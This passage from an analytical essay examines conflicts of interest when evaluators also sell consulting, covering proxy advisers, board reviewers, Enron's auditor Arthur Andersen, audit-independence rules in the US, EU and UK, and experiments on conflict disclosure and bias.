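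The thesis offers little support for the idea that investors punish companies for ISS's conflict, but it doesn't show that they trust ISS either. ISS issues its recommendations before the meeting, so share prices may already have adjusted. The sample also includes only companies in the S&P 500 in 2020, which leaves out any that had done badly enough to drop out by then.

The definition of a suspicious meeting is also imprecise, because ISS and Glass Lewis can disagree for innocent reasons. Choi, Fisch and Kahan found in an earlier study that ISS gave most weight to governance when judging directors, while Glass Lewis gave most weight to auditing and disclosure. These differences make favouritism harder to detect, but also give a fund that reads both advisers a better chance of spotting a board's faults.

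### The wall between research and consulting

ISS relies mainly on internal separation. Its *FAQs Engagement on Proxy Research* states that the research department is separate from ISS-Corporate, gives ISS-Corporate's customers no preferential treatment and has no obligation to support their proposals. It also warns companies not to take anything an ISS-Corporate employee says as a guarantee of a favourable recommendation.

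The law firm Perkins Coie, in *One Thing NEVER to Do When Engaging with ISS* (2022), advises companies never to tell ISS's researchers that they subscribe to its consulting service. ISS's firewall, like the Joint Commission's, works by keeping evaluators from knowing who the customers are. But this depends partly on the companies' discretion, and a company that believed a subscription would help might be tempted to hint that it had one.

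The firewall around ISS's individual voting recommendations can do less to prevent conflicts of interest among the people who write its voting policies. They don't need to know who the consulting arm's customers are to see that complicated rules create demand for someone to explain them, and Perkins Coie says the consulting arm sells help understanding those rules. Governance is complicated enough to produce long rules without this motive. There is no evidence that ISS has written its rules to create demand for consulting, but the firewall would not prevent it from doing so.

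Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator that owns most of ISS, has promised not to interfere in ISS's research, according to ISS's *Due Diligence Compliance Package* (2025). The promise addresses the kind of pressure that critics suspect at Moody's and S&P, where the owner's other customers had an interest in the ESG ratings. ISS still has its own interest in selling consulting, which the promise does not address.

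### How proxy advisers judge a board's oversight of AI

Glass Lewis added a section on AI to its American voting guidelines for 2025. It normally leaves a board's oversight of AI out of its recommendations. But if poor oversight or management of AI has caused material harm to shareholders, Glass Lewis looks at which directors were responsible and how the board responded, and it may recommend voting against them. ISS's guidelines for the same year had no separate test for AI, but allowed it to oppose directors for material failures of risk oversight in general.

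The test is hard to game because a board fails only after harm has occurred, so coaching from a course or consultant isn't enough to pass. But it measures competence poorly, because a board that has never asked what its company's AI systems do will pass until harm occurs. Because the test counts harm to shareholders, it could also miss an AI system that injured the public at little cost to the company.

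Investors who want an earlier warning could ask whether a committee has formal responsibility for AI, whether any director has relevant experience, and how often managers report to the board. Companies can disclose all of this, but a consultant could help a board satisfy every item in a few weeks without making the board any better at questioning managers. If ISS adopted such a checklist, explaining it to companies would fit into ISS-Corporate's existing business. The self-review threat would be small if the consultants only explained the checklist, but larger if they designed a board's AI committee and ISS then gave the board credit for having one.

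### What American governments did in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 President Trump ordered several federal agencies to examine proxy advisers' practices, including their conflicts of interest. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026) lists a Federal Trade Commission antitrust investigation of ISS and Glass Lewis, reportedly opened in November 2025, and lawsuits that Florida, Texas, Nebraska, Iowa and West Virginia have filed against ISS since late 2025. Missouri sued ISS in November 2026, according to Dickerson's *Hanaway sues ISS, claims it's secretly pushing ESG agenda* (2026). The states mainly allege that ISS put environmental and social goals ahead of investors' returns.

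The Department of Justice came closest to addressing the consulting conflict. In 1987 it told ISS in a letter that it had no current intention of challenging its business under antitrust law, and on August 5, 2026, it withdrew that letter. Godoy (2026) reports in *US Justice Department raises antitrust concerns over proxy advisers* that ISS had originally said it would not advise any company on its operations or business activities. The department said this was no longer true, because ISS now advises companies on executive pay and governance. ISS could answer that its promise gave buying, producing and selling goods as examples, and that governance is different. The department also objected that ISS and Glass Lewis together control more than 90% of the market. Morrison Foerster points out that withdrawing the letter is not an enforcement action, and ISS-Corporate can go on selling advice.

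Some state laws could make proxy advisers more lenient. Several states have passed or considered laws that require advisers to justify sustainability-related recommendations in financial terms. According to Law360's *Kan. Proxy Adviser Law Blocked For Viewpoint Discrimination*, ISS and Glass Lewis argued that a Kansas law placed burdensome requirements on recommendations that go against management's wishes, and a federal judge blocked it from taking effect. An adviser that has to do extra work only when it opposes management has a reason to agree more often. Such a law would add to the incentive that critics worry ISS already has from its consulting income, and would give Glass Lewis a similar incentive even without a consulting arm.

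In September 2026 ISS asked a federal court to reject part of an SEC subpoena. The subpoena demanded millions of lines of data on ISS clients' votes, according to ISS STOXX's *ISS Challenges Unconstitutional SEC Request for Client Voting Information* (2026). Those records could show how closely investors follow ISS, but the SEC would also need ISS-Corporate's customer list to find out whether ISS favours its consulting customers.

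On December 1, 2026, the SEC issued new guidance for fund managers, the change most likely to affect proxy advisers' influence. Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, reports that managers of index funds and similar products may agree with their clients not to vote, or to vote only on certain matters. They may also use mirror voting, in which a fund splits its votes in the same proportions as the company's other shareholders. Managers that no longer have to form an opinion on every proposal have less need for proxy advisers' recommendations.

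Mirror voting could nevertheless increase ISS's influence. Suppose index funds own 20% of a company, investors who follow ISS own another 20%, and everyone votes. If the index funds start mirroring the other shareholders' votes instead of making their own decisions, the other 80% of the shares determine the outcome. ISS's followers then hold a quarter of the deciding votes, up from a fifth.

Funds are also letting their own investors choose a voting policy. Vanguard's programme grew from 82,000 participants to 507,000 in about a year, and covered $151.3 billion in assets by July 2026. Weighted by assets, 38% of participants chose to vote with the company's board, and only 1% chose mirror voting. Voting with the board avoids the proxy advisers' conflict of interest, but it means accepting the board's assessment of itself.

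### Board reviewers

Proxy advisers are outside the company and rely mostly on public documents. A board reviewer interviews the directors and may watch them at work, so it can learn far more about how they supervise managers. It also depends more on the directors, because the board usually chooses the reviewer and receives the report.

| Judge | Who pays for the verdict | Who acts on it | What else the firm may sell to the company |
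|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | Investors | Shareholders, when they vote | Governance and pay consulting, through ISS-Corporate |
| Glass Lewis | Investors | Shareholders, when they vote | No comparable consulting in 2020 |
| Board reviewer | The company | Mainly the board | Training, director search, governance advice |

The UK Corporate Governance Code expects the 350 largest companies on the London market to have an outside review of their boards at least every three years. The company should name the reviewer in its annual report and disclose any other connection the reviewer has with the company or its directors. Shareholders can learn from this that the reviewer also trains the board, but not whether the training work affected the review.

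Different side businesses bias a reviewer in different ways. A reviewer that also sells training has a reason to judge a board harshly before selling it a course and leniently afterwards. A reviewer that also recruits directors is tempted to find that the board needs new members, but only until it has placed some. At the next review it is judging its own candidates, and criticising them would reflect badly on its recruiting.

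If a company follows ecoDa's advice and lists services that its reviewer may never provide, the list should cover whatever the next review will judge, including recruiting directors, training them and designing the board's committees. Letting the reviewer survey directors' fees at similar companies would be safer, although the income could still matter to a small reviewing firm.

How much a cap on other services restricts a reviewer depends on the period it covers. Suppose a company pays £60,000 for a review every three years and caps the reviewer's other work at half that fee. A cap on the three-year total would limit the reviewer to £30,000 from other services, while an annual cap would allow up to £90,000 over the same period, more than the fee for the review.

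Limiting a reviewer's tenure addresses familiarity, since a firm that reviews a board every three years has known it for six years by the third review. If only the firm's team changes, as Sodali suggests, the new team will use the same questionnaire and the same idea of a good board, so it will probably miss whatever the first team's method missed. A new firm might find it, but if the board's score fell, the board could not tell whether it had got worse or the new reviewer was stricter.

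All these rules are based on the assumption that outside reviews are worth protecting, but there is little evidence for it. Carillion's board received an excellent review months before the company collapsed, but one failure isn't enough to judge reviews in general. The disasters that good supervision should prevent are so rare that a study would need a large sample to measure the effect of reviews. Suppose 2% of large companies suffer a serious governance failure each year, and an outside review halves the risk. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual threshold, a researcher would need to follow about 2,300 reviewed boards and 2,300 unreviewed ones for a year. Britain has only 350 companies in the relevant group, and all of them are supposed to have reviews under the code, so there are few unreviewed boards to compare them with.

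A regulator about to introduce compulsory reviews could allow a better test by choosing at random which boards go first. Researchers could then compare early and late boards, much as Ash and colleagues compared judges who took the economics course in different years. They would still need to measure an outcome more common than a collapse, such as corrections to the accounts or fines. Counting the reviewer's recommendations that each board carried out would be easier, but a high count would show only that the board agreed with its reviewer.

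## Auditors that also consult for the companies they audit

Audits are easier to check than board reviews. Thousands of companies publish audited accounts every year, and some later have to correct them. Since 2001, listed American companies have had to publish what they pay their auditors for audits and for other work. Researchers can therefore test whether auditors approve worse accounts from companies that pay them more for other work.

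The conflict here comes from advising the company one grades, rather than the overseer.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an energy trader, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt on December 2, 2001. It had made its finances look healthier by moving billions of dollars of business off its books, partly through funds run by its finance chief. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts.

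Andersen audited Enron and also consulted for it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) puts Enron's payments to Andersen in 2000 at about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Some of the advice concerned the deals that later brought the company down. Andersen charged $5.7 million for advice on two groups of off-the-books partnerships, then audited accounts that depended on them. CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) quotes Enron's internal inquiry, which concluded that Andersen "did not fulfill its professional responsibilities" in the audits.

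Enron called the arrangement an "integrated audit", and most of its directors liked it. Robert Jaedicke, a former dean of Stanford's business school who chaired the board's audit committee for more than ten years, told investigators that Enron benefited from having its auditor involved day to day and helping to design complex deals from the start. Another director, John Wakeham, whom Enron was then paying $72,000 a year for consulting, worried that Andersen might be too close to the managers.

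Jaedicke was probably right that Andersen learned a great deal about Enron, as auditors are supposed to do by advising a company, but little of that knowledge reached the directors. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, Andersen's staff voiced many misgivings about the accounting to each other but went along with it. In March 2001, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his role overseeing the Enron work. The directors said they had known nothing about Bass's removal or the misgivings. None of the audit committee members interviewed had ever telephoned Andersen directly.

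The committee reviewed Andersen's independence every year, mainly by asking Andersen whether it was independent. When a senator asked Jaedicke at a hearing whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management, he said no and added, "They would not last very long if they did that."

Enron does not show that consulting caused the bad audits. Without any consulting, Andersen would still have had a $25 million audit fee to lose, and Enron could still have asked it to remove an awkward partner. The magazine CFO reported that Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, rejected the idea that consulting fees had made the firm less vigilant. He had an obvious reason to deny it, but there was no otherwise identical company, whose auditor sold it only audits, to compare with Enron. Many other companies bought advice from their auditors in 2000 and did not collapse.

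The courts did not settle whether consulting had influenced Andersen's audits either, because the criminal case against the firm was about destroying documents. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, which all but put the firm out of business, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. Morrison (2004), a former Andersen accountant, argues that staff had destroyed only such things as duplicate memos and old magazines, and had done so before Andersen received any subpoena.

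Another adviser to Enron's board, the consulting firm Towers Perrin, came closer to the dual role. Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the board's compensation committee, testified that he did not worry about high executive pay because he checked regularly with Towers Perrin, who told him that Enron was "right on target". The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the committee mostly deferred to plans suggested by managers and pay consultants, and aimed mainly to keep up with competitors' pay. In early 2001 Enron paid its executives almost $750 million in bonuses for a year in which it earned $975 million. Apparently no one on the committee had ever added up the bonuses. If Towers Perrin also judged pay by what competitors offered, its reassurance could not have revealed this mistake.

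### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned

The subcommittee wanted to stop auditors from doing any consulting for the companies they audit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed later the same month, did not go that far. It bans an audit firm from selling eight kinds of service to a listed company while auditing it:

- bookkeeping
- designing or installing financial information systems
- appraisals and valuations
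- actuarial work
- internal auditing
- management and personnel functions
- brokerage, investment advice and investment banking
- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit.

Most of the list deals with the self-review threat. A firm that values a client's factory, for example, would later have to audit its own valuation. The SEC's rules make some exceptions for the first five services when it is reasonable to conclude that the auditor will not have to audit the results.

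The act is less strict about the self-interest threat. An auditor may sell most other services, including tax work, if the company's audit committee approves them in advance, and the law does not limit how much the auditor may earn from them. Enron's committee members told investigators they had never seen any sign of a problem with Andersen's independence, so they might well have approved whatever the law allowed.

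The act also created a cooling-off period, under which a firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. It established the PCAOB, which regulates audit firms under the SEC's supervision and can add services to the banned list.

### Four studies of what clients paid

The duty to disclose fees came from an SEC rule adopted before Enron collapsed. Palmrose, a professor of auditing, and a co-author objected that the SEC was using disclosure to suggest that large non-audit fees alone proved a lack of independence. Palmrose's professorship was named after PricewaterhouseCoopers, one of the largest audit firms, but the objection was fair, because a fee gives an auditor something to lose without proving that the auditor gave way to the client.

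Researchers have looked for that evidence in several places, including earnings management, in which managers use the freedom that accounting rules allow to reach the profit they want. Suppose customers owe a company $200 million and it normally expects 5% of that to go unpaid, so it should set aside $10 million. If it sets aside only $4 million, its profit is $6 million higher although nothing about the business has changed. Such entries are called accruals, and they record income or costs at a different time from when cash changes hands. Researchers use a statistical model to predict a company's normal accruals and treat the remainder, called discretionary accruals, as a possible sign of manipulation. Another possible sign is a profit that barely meets stock analysts' forecasts.

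*The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found both signs of earnings management more often at companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) used different methods and disagreed.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied going-concern warnings, in which an auditor states substantial doubt that a company can survive the coming year. Clients dread these warnings because they may alarm lenders and suppliers, so an auditor who wanted to please a client would be tempted to leave one out.

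*Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) looks at companies that later restated their accounts, publishing corrected figures. The trade article *Study: Tax Work Doesn't Compromise Auditor Objectivity* reports the sample size.

| Study | Sample | Sign of a weak audit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankel and colleagues | About 3,000 companies that disclosed their fees in early 2001 | Profits that just meet forecasts; large discretionary accruals | Both more common where the auditor sold more other services |
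| Ashbaugh and colleagues | About 3,000 companies, fees for the same period | The same, but with accruals adjusted for the company's performance | No reliable link with profits that just meet forecasts or with accruals that raise profit |
| DeFond and colleagues | More than 1,100 companies in financial distress | No going-concern warning | No link with other services |
| Kinney and colleagues | 382 companies that restated their accounts and 443 similar ones that did not, 1995 to 2000 | Restatement | Less common with tax work, more common with unspecified services, no significant increase with systems design or internal auditing |

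The first two studies disagree mainly because they measured accruals differently. Frankel and colleagues measured the size of discretionary accruals, whether they raised or lowered profit. But a cautious auditor who makes a company set aside too much money also produces a large accrual that lowers profit. Ashbaugh and colleagues separated the two kinds and found no link with accruals that raise profit, which are the ones a company would want a lenient auditor to accept. They also adjusted for unusually good or bad years, which produce unusual accruals without any manipulation.

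Even the original results were mixed. The working-paper version, Johnson, Nelson and Frankel (2002), reports no link between non-audit services and the other profit targets it tested. Frankel and colleagues also found fewer signs of earnings management where audit fees were higher. If auditors simply gave way to clients that paid them a lot, high audit fees should have been linked to as much earnings management as high consulting fees. Perhaps a larger audit fee also pays for more checking, which offsets the temptation to give way.

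Investors seem to have been slightly worried. Share prices fell on the day companies disclosed unexpectedly high non-audit fees, but Frankel and colleagues describe the effect as small. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* quotes them calling it "modest evidence" that investors wanted compensation for a riskier audit.

The study of going-concern warnings has the advantage of measuring a decision made by the auditor rather than an accounting entry chosen by managers. DeFond and colleagues thought that the fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the fees. But an auditor has least to gain from leniency when a company is close to bankruptcy, because the company may not survive to buy more advice and its creditors will look for someone to sue. An auditor who is firm with a failing client could still be lenient with a prosperous one.

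The restatement study is the most directly relevant to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act because it examines each type of service separately. Kinney and colleagues found no significant increase in restatements with systems design or internal auditing, both of which Congress banned. Tax work, which Congress left legal, was associated with fewer restatements. "Unspecified" services were associated with more, but this result is hard to interpret because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what those services were. They may have included advice on mergers, which complicate a company's accounts regardless of who audits them. The significant results came mainly from the larger companies in the sample.

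### Why the fees can mislead

Companies in trouble tend to buy more advice, and they would have more errors in their accounts even without it. Suppose 500 companies are going through an upheaval, such as a merger or a new accounting system, and 20% of them will restate their accounts. Another 500 are stable, and 5% of them will restate theirs. Advice doesn't change either rate, but 60% of the first group buy it from their auditor, compared with 20% of the second.

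Of the 400 companies that buy advice, 65 (about 16%) restate their accounts, compared with 60 (10%) of the 600 that don't buy it. A researcher who compared only those two rates would conclude that advice makes errors much more likely. Comparing similar companies, as Kinney and colleagues did, reduces this problem, but only for the kinds of trouble that appear in the data.

Clients also choose their auditors. A company that plans to stretch the rules may look for a lenient firm and then buy advice there too for convenience. Consulting would then be correlated with bad accounts without causing them, and banning it would not make the firm any stricter. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement for AI auditors so that developers cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. Selection can also hide a real effect of consulting on audits. If audit committees allow large consulting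 contracts only where they trust the auditor to stay firm, the data will contain few large contracts with auditors who might give way.

Restatements are also limited as a measure of audit quality because they include only errors that somebody has discovered. The auditor that approved the original accounts is often best placed to find an error, but a lenient auditor may be as reluctant to reopen the accounts as it was to question them. A low number of restatements can therefore mean either that there were few errors or that few were found.

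The research on Indian credit ratings avoided much of this by comparing two agencies' ratings of the same company in the same year. A listed company in the US normally has only one auditor, so audit researchers have no second opinion to compare. This may partly explain why studies find a fairly clear bias in rating agencies but not in auditors. Auditors may also have more to fear, since investors can sue them over false accounts.

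In a 2014 review of auditing research, DeFond and Zhang found little evidence that non-audit services make auditors less independent in practice, but some evidence that investors think they do. Mark DeFond also co-wrote the going-concern study, though other reviewers have reached similar conclusions. Almost all recent American studies cover a market where the most suspect services are already banned, so they cannot show that the ban was unnecessary.

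Beardsley, Imdieke and Omer (2021) studied whether selling other services distracts a whole audit office from auditing. They found more restatements among the clients of offices that put more emphasis on non-audit services, and argued that lost independence was not the only explanation. Comparing an office's clients that buy these services with those that don't would miss the effect of distraction, because both groups' audits would suffer. Similarly, a governance institute's board evaluations could suffer if its best people spend most of their time on courses.

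### Knowledge spillover

Supporters of combined services argue that advising a client teaches the auditor about that client, which makes the audit better or cheaper. Economists call this knowledge spillover. Jaedicke made this argument about Andersen, and defenders of board reviewers who sell other services rely on it too.

An audit protects shareholders only if the auditor both discovers an error and reports it. Suppose an auditor that sells a company nothing else discovers 60% of serious errors and reports 90% of those, so it exposes 54% of all serious errors. If an auditor that also advises the company discovers 75%, it must report at least 72% of those to expose as many. If it reports only 65% of them, it exposes just 49% of all serious errors, even though it discovers more. Andersen seems to have discovered a lot at Enron and reported too little of it.

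Early researchers looked for spillover in the price of audits. Simunic (1984) and Palmrose (1986) found that clients that bought advice from their auditors paid more for their audits, though one might expect them to pay less if advising saves the auditor work. This doesn't disprove spillover, because complicated companies need both more advice and more auditing.

The best evidence in favour of auditors also consulting comes from tax work. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor had fewer restatements, which Kinney and colleagues interpret as consistent with a net benefit. Tax work could plausibly teach an auditor about the company, because a tax adviser has to understand how its transactions work and the tax charge is one of the harder figures in the accounts. But well-organised companies may be more willing to let their auditor handle their taxes, and an auditor that sells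 tax work may be slower to admit an error in it.

A rule change in the mid-2000s allowed a better test. The PCAOB stopped auditors from selling aggressive tax schemes to audit clients and from doing personal tax work for executives involved in preparing the accounts. Lennox (2016) compared companies that had to cut back on tax services from their auditors with companies that the rules hardly affected. The first group's audits should have improved if tax work had been corrupting them, and become worse if it had been helping auditors understand the company. Lennox found no significant change. The two effects may have cancelled out, or both may be small. The banned schemes may also have been a kind of tax work that teaches auditors little.

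Some evidence supports spillover from tax work, but there is little evidence about the other services. The case for spillover is even weaker when a consultant trains a board. A tax adviser learns facts about the company that the auditor can use, whereas a trainer who evaluates the board is partly judging their own course. In that respect, a governance course resembles the accounting systems that auditors may no longer design for their clients.

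### The European fee cap

A 2014 European Union regulation, in effect since June 2016, limits which other services the auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers may sell to those clients and how much they may earn from them. Its list of banned services is longer than the American one and includes most tax work, though member states may allow some tax and valuation services that have little effect on the accounts. The regulation also bars auditors from auditing a client if they designed its financial controls in the year before the audit begins.

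The regulation caps fees for the services that remain legal. Once an auditor has sold them to a client for three years in a row, its fees for them in the next year may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over those three years. If the average audit fee were $25 million, the cap would be $17.5 million. Even if all the services in Enron's $27 million consulting bill had been legal, the bill would have had to fall by more than a third.

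A cap on advisory fees is easy to check, and it limits the self-interest threat in a way that a list of banned services cannot. But the cap is a share of the audit fee, so it allows larger and more tempting sums when the audit fee is higher. An auditor that earns €10 million from an audit may sell the client up to €7 million of advice, while one that earns €100,000 may sell only €70,000. A client can also raise the limit by paying more for the audit. The same ratio would be strict for cheap board reviews. Under it, the New Zealand institute could not sell even two places on its one-day course to a board that had paid for the basic evaluation.

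### Operational separation in Britain

Britain has kept the 70% cap, and it lists the services that auditors of listed companies may provide rather than those they may not. In 2020 its regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), also introduced operational separation, under which the four largest firms agreed to run their British audit practices apart from the rest of their business. According to the FRC's *Big Four audit firms conclude transition period of operational separation* (2024), each firm now has an independent audit board and is more open about payments between the two sides. Operational separation is also meant to keep audit partners' profits roughly in line with what the audit practice earns, so that they gain less from their colleagues' consulting.

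Tax Research UK's *The Financial Reporting Council refuses to bite the bullet* (2020) objects that the firms have not been split up. Under the principles, auditors are not consultants and should not be seen as such, but the two still share a brand and an owner. The firewalls at the Indian rating agencies had a similar weakness. Operational separation goes further than those firewalls if it changes how auditors are paid.

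The evidence that separation works is thin. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) finds all four firms "materially compliant" with the policy and credits it with better audits and a clearer focus on audit culture. Inspectors found problems with ethics and independence in 36% of the inspections that covered the subject in 2025/26, down from 53% the year before. But those percentages are based on only five findings in 2025/26 and eight the year before. If each finding came from a different audit, the rate fell from 8 in 15 to 5 in 14, which could easily be chance. The figures also include firms the policy never applied to. And the FRC designed the policy it is assessing, so it too faces a self-review threat.

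No law requires the separation. The government dropped its planned audit reform bill in January 2026, so the policy depends on the firms' agreement with the regulator, according to CPIA (2026), a British centre for research on auditing. The FRC is also reducing its checks and now plans to review two of the four firms fully each year, while the other two confirm their own compliance.

### American rules under review

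Sibayan (2025), in *SEC's Chief Accountant Discusses Audit Inspections, Conflict-of-Interest Rule Changes*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering changes to its rules on auditors' conflicts of interest, which grew out of Enron. In a statement published the same month, the SEC gave two reasons to revisit the rules: auditors and their clients are adopting AI, and private equity funds are buying into audit firms. A fund that owns part of an audit firm may also own companies that the firm audits or advises, which makes conflicts harder to trace.

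The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, denies any plan to weaken the auditor independence rules. Ho (2026) reports in *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* that Hohl is updating the SEC's guidance and listening to companies that complain of having no choice of auditor. The complaint is plausible for a multinational that only the four largest firms can audit. If any of those firms is installing the company's accounting system or doing its internal auditing, it cannot become the company's auditor until that work ends, which may take years.

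American regulators are proposing to reduce checks on auditors and companies. The SEC replaced the PCAOB's leadership in January 2026, and Accounting Today's *SEC Plans Changes on Audit and Accounting Requirements* (2026) predicts that the new board will be friendlier to the industry. In May, Hohl said that the PCAOB did not need its own independence rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). The SEC also proposed to exempt many more companies from having an auditor examine their internal financial controls. One of the size thresholds would rise from $700 million to $2 billion, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026).

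The EU has also been cutting requirements, though it has kept its list of banned services and its fee cap. Under simplification measures agreed in December 2025, far fewer companies will have to publish sustainability reports and pay someone, often their auditor, to check them.

The PCAOB's own proposal matters most for the question of who evaluates auditors. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that it would drop a 2024 requirement for the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. PCAOB inspectors would still visit the firms.

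## Whether disclosure, separation or a different payer reduces the bias

Most of the research on rating agencies and auditors observed evaluators under existing rules. It can show that conflicts of interest distort grades, but it offers less evidence about what would prevent this. Experimenters have tested disclosure, rewards for accuracy and a change of payer more directly. There are detailed international rules for separating teachers from examiners, but much less evidence about the effects of doing so.

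### Disclosure

Disclosure is cheap, and almost every policy on conflicts of interest includes it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested it in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* by asking people to guess the value of the coins in a jar. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives the full results.

In the experiment, 147 students acted as either estimators or advisers. Six jars each held between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's written suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. An estimator could earn $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse guess, and nothing for a guess off by more than $5.

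One group of advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. The other two groups earned more the further the guess exceeded the true value, up to $5.50. Estimators advised by one of these two groups saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion, explaining how the adviser earned money. Those advised by the other group had no warning.

| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from a high guess, undisclosed | Adviser gains from a high guess, disclosed |
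|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure led advisers with a conflict to raise their suggestions by another $4. Estimators seem to have trusted these suggestions less, since the gap between suggestion and guess grew by about $2.50, but that was not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain suggests that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount what they said. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, which Cain calls moral licensing.

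Estimators had a hard task because they were warned that the advice was probably too high, but not by how much. People also find it difficult to ignore a number they have seen. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read a warning that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up, or down. The figures strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

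The coin experiment is flawed because even impartial advisers undervalued the jars, so inflated advice partly corrected a common mistake. With disclosure, the average guess of $18.14 almost matched the jars' true average of $18.16. Disclosure still hurt estimators because their individual guesses were further from the true values, some too high and others too low. Their loss of earnings just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but met it when Cain recalculated the loss using the impartial advisers' average estimates as the jars' values.

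Cain's second experiment used something people could judge better, the prices of four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested an average of $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 when they had to write out the disclosure by hand. The 261 participants worked in fixed pairs for four rounds, which gave estimators some chance to learn whether to trust their adviser. Disclosure again helped advisers and hurt estimators.

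Later researchers have looked for conditions under which disclosure does less harm. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, combined disclosure with the power to punish advisers. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added reputation and competition to the coin-jar experiment, and suggest that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm in some experiments. But they argue that disclosure works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying.

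A second opinion seems to help more than a warning. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it alongside unbiased advice. Robertson (2011) found that an unbiased adviser did more than anything else to help laypeople perform well, but that laypeople were poor judges of when they needed one.

Shareholders who learn that a board's reviewer also trained the board are in a worse position than the estimators, who knew that their adviser wanted a high guess. A reviewer that sells training may have graded the board too low before the course or too high after it, so shareholders may not know which way to correct the grade.

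The best argument for disclosure is that it can change evaluators' behaviour before anyone reads it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, attribute its benefits more to changes in the discloser's behaviour than to readers' scepticism. A reviewer that would be embarrassed to announce its training income might stop selling training to boards it reviews. Or it might instead sell the training through a sister company that the disclosure rule doesn't cover. Cain warns that advisers will go to some expense to avoid triggering disclosure.

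### Good intentions and rewards for accuracy

The advisers in the coin experiment mostly knew they were exaggerating, but an evaluator who wants to be fair may still be biased. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether people can set aside a partisan role when they gain by being honest.

The experiment began with 139 professional auditors, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. All had recently moved from Arthur Andersen to one of the four largest accounting firms, after Andersen's conviction in the Enron affair. Each auditor judged five difficult accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. Chance alone would produce a difference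 at least this large about 4% of the time. The auditors had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias", so they had some reason to be on their guard.

The second experiment put 112 people into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients on the price, then privately gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's true value. The experimenters asked for an impartial estimate and offered $3 for one within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of accounting and finance professors had chosen.

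The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their roles had affected them but greatly underestimated the effect. Their estimates implied a gap of only about $1 million between the two groups, but the actual gap was almost $8 million.

Some of these agents earned a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped for more business from the client. The type of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations. In a third experiment every agent earned a fixed $9, and the sellers' agents still gave valuations about $5 million higher. Agents who never met their clients seemed less biased than those who did, but this difference could be due to chance.

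These results count against remedies that rely on evaluators' integrity. A trainer may sincerely promise to evaluate a board impartially and still grade their own course generously. A flat fee may not solve the problem either, since agents paid a flat fee were also biased.

Moore and colleagues' experiments may not represent a professional evaluator's incentives, though. The reward was only $3, and the agents faced no penalty for being wrong. Each group had so few agents that the experiments could have missed a moderate effect of pay. The agents had also just argued for one side, whereas a governance trainer doesn't normally argue that the board is competent. The trainer's stake in the course may have a similar effect, but these experiments did not test that.

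### Separating teachers from examiners

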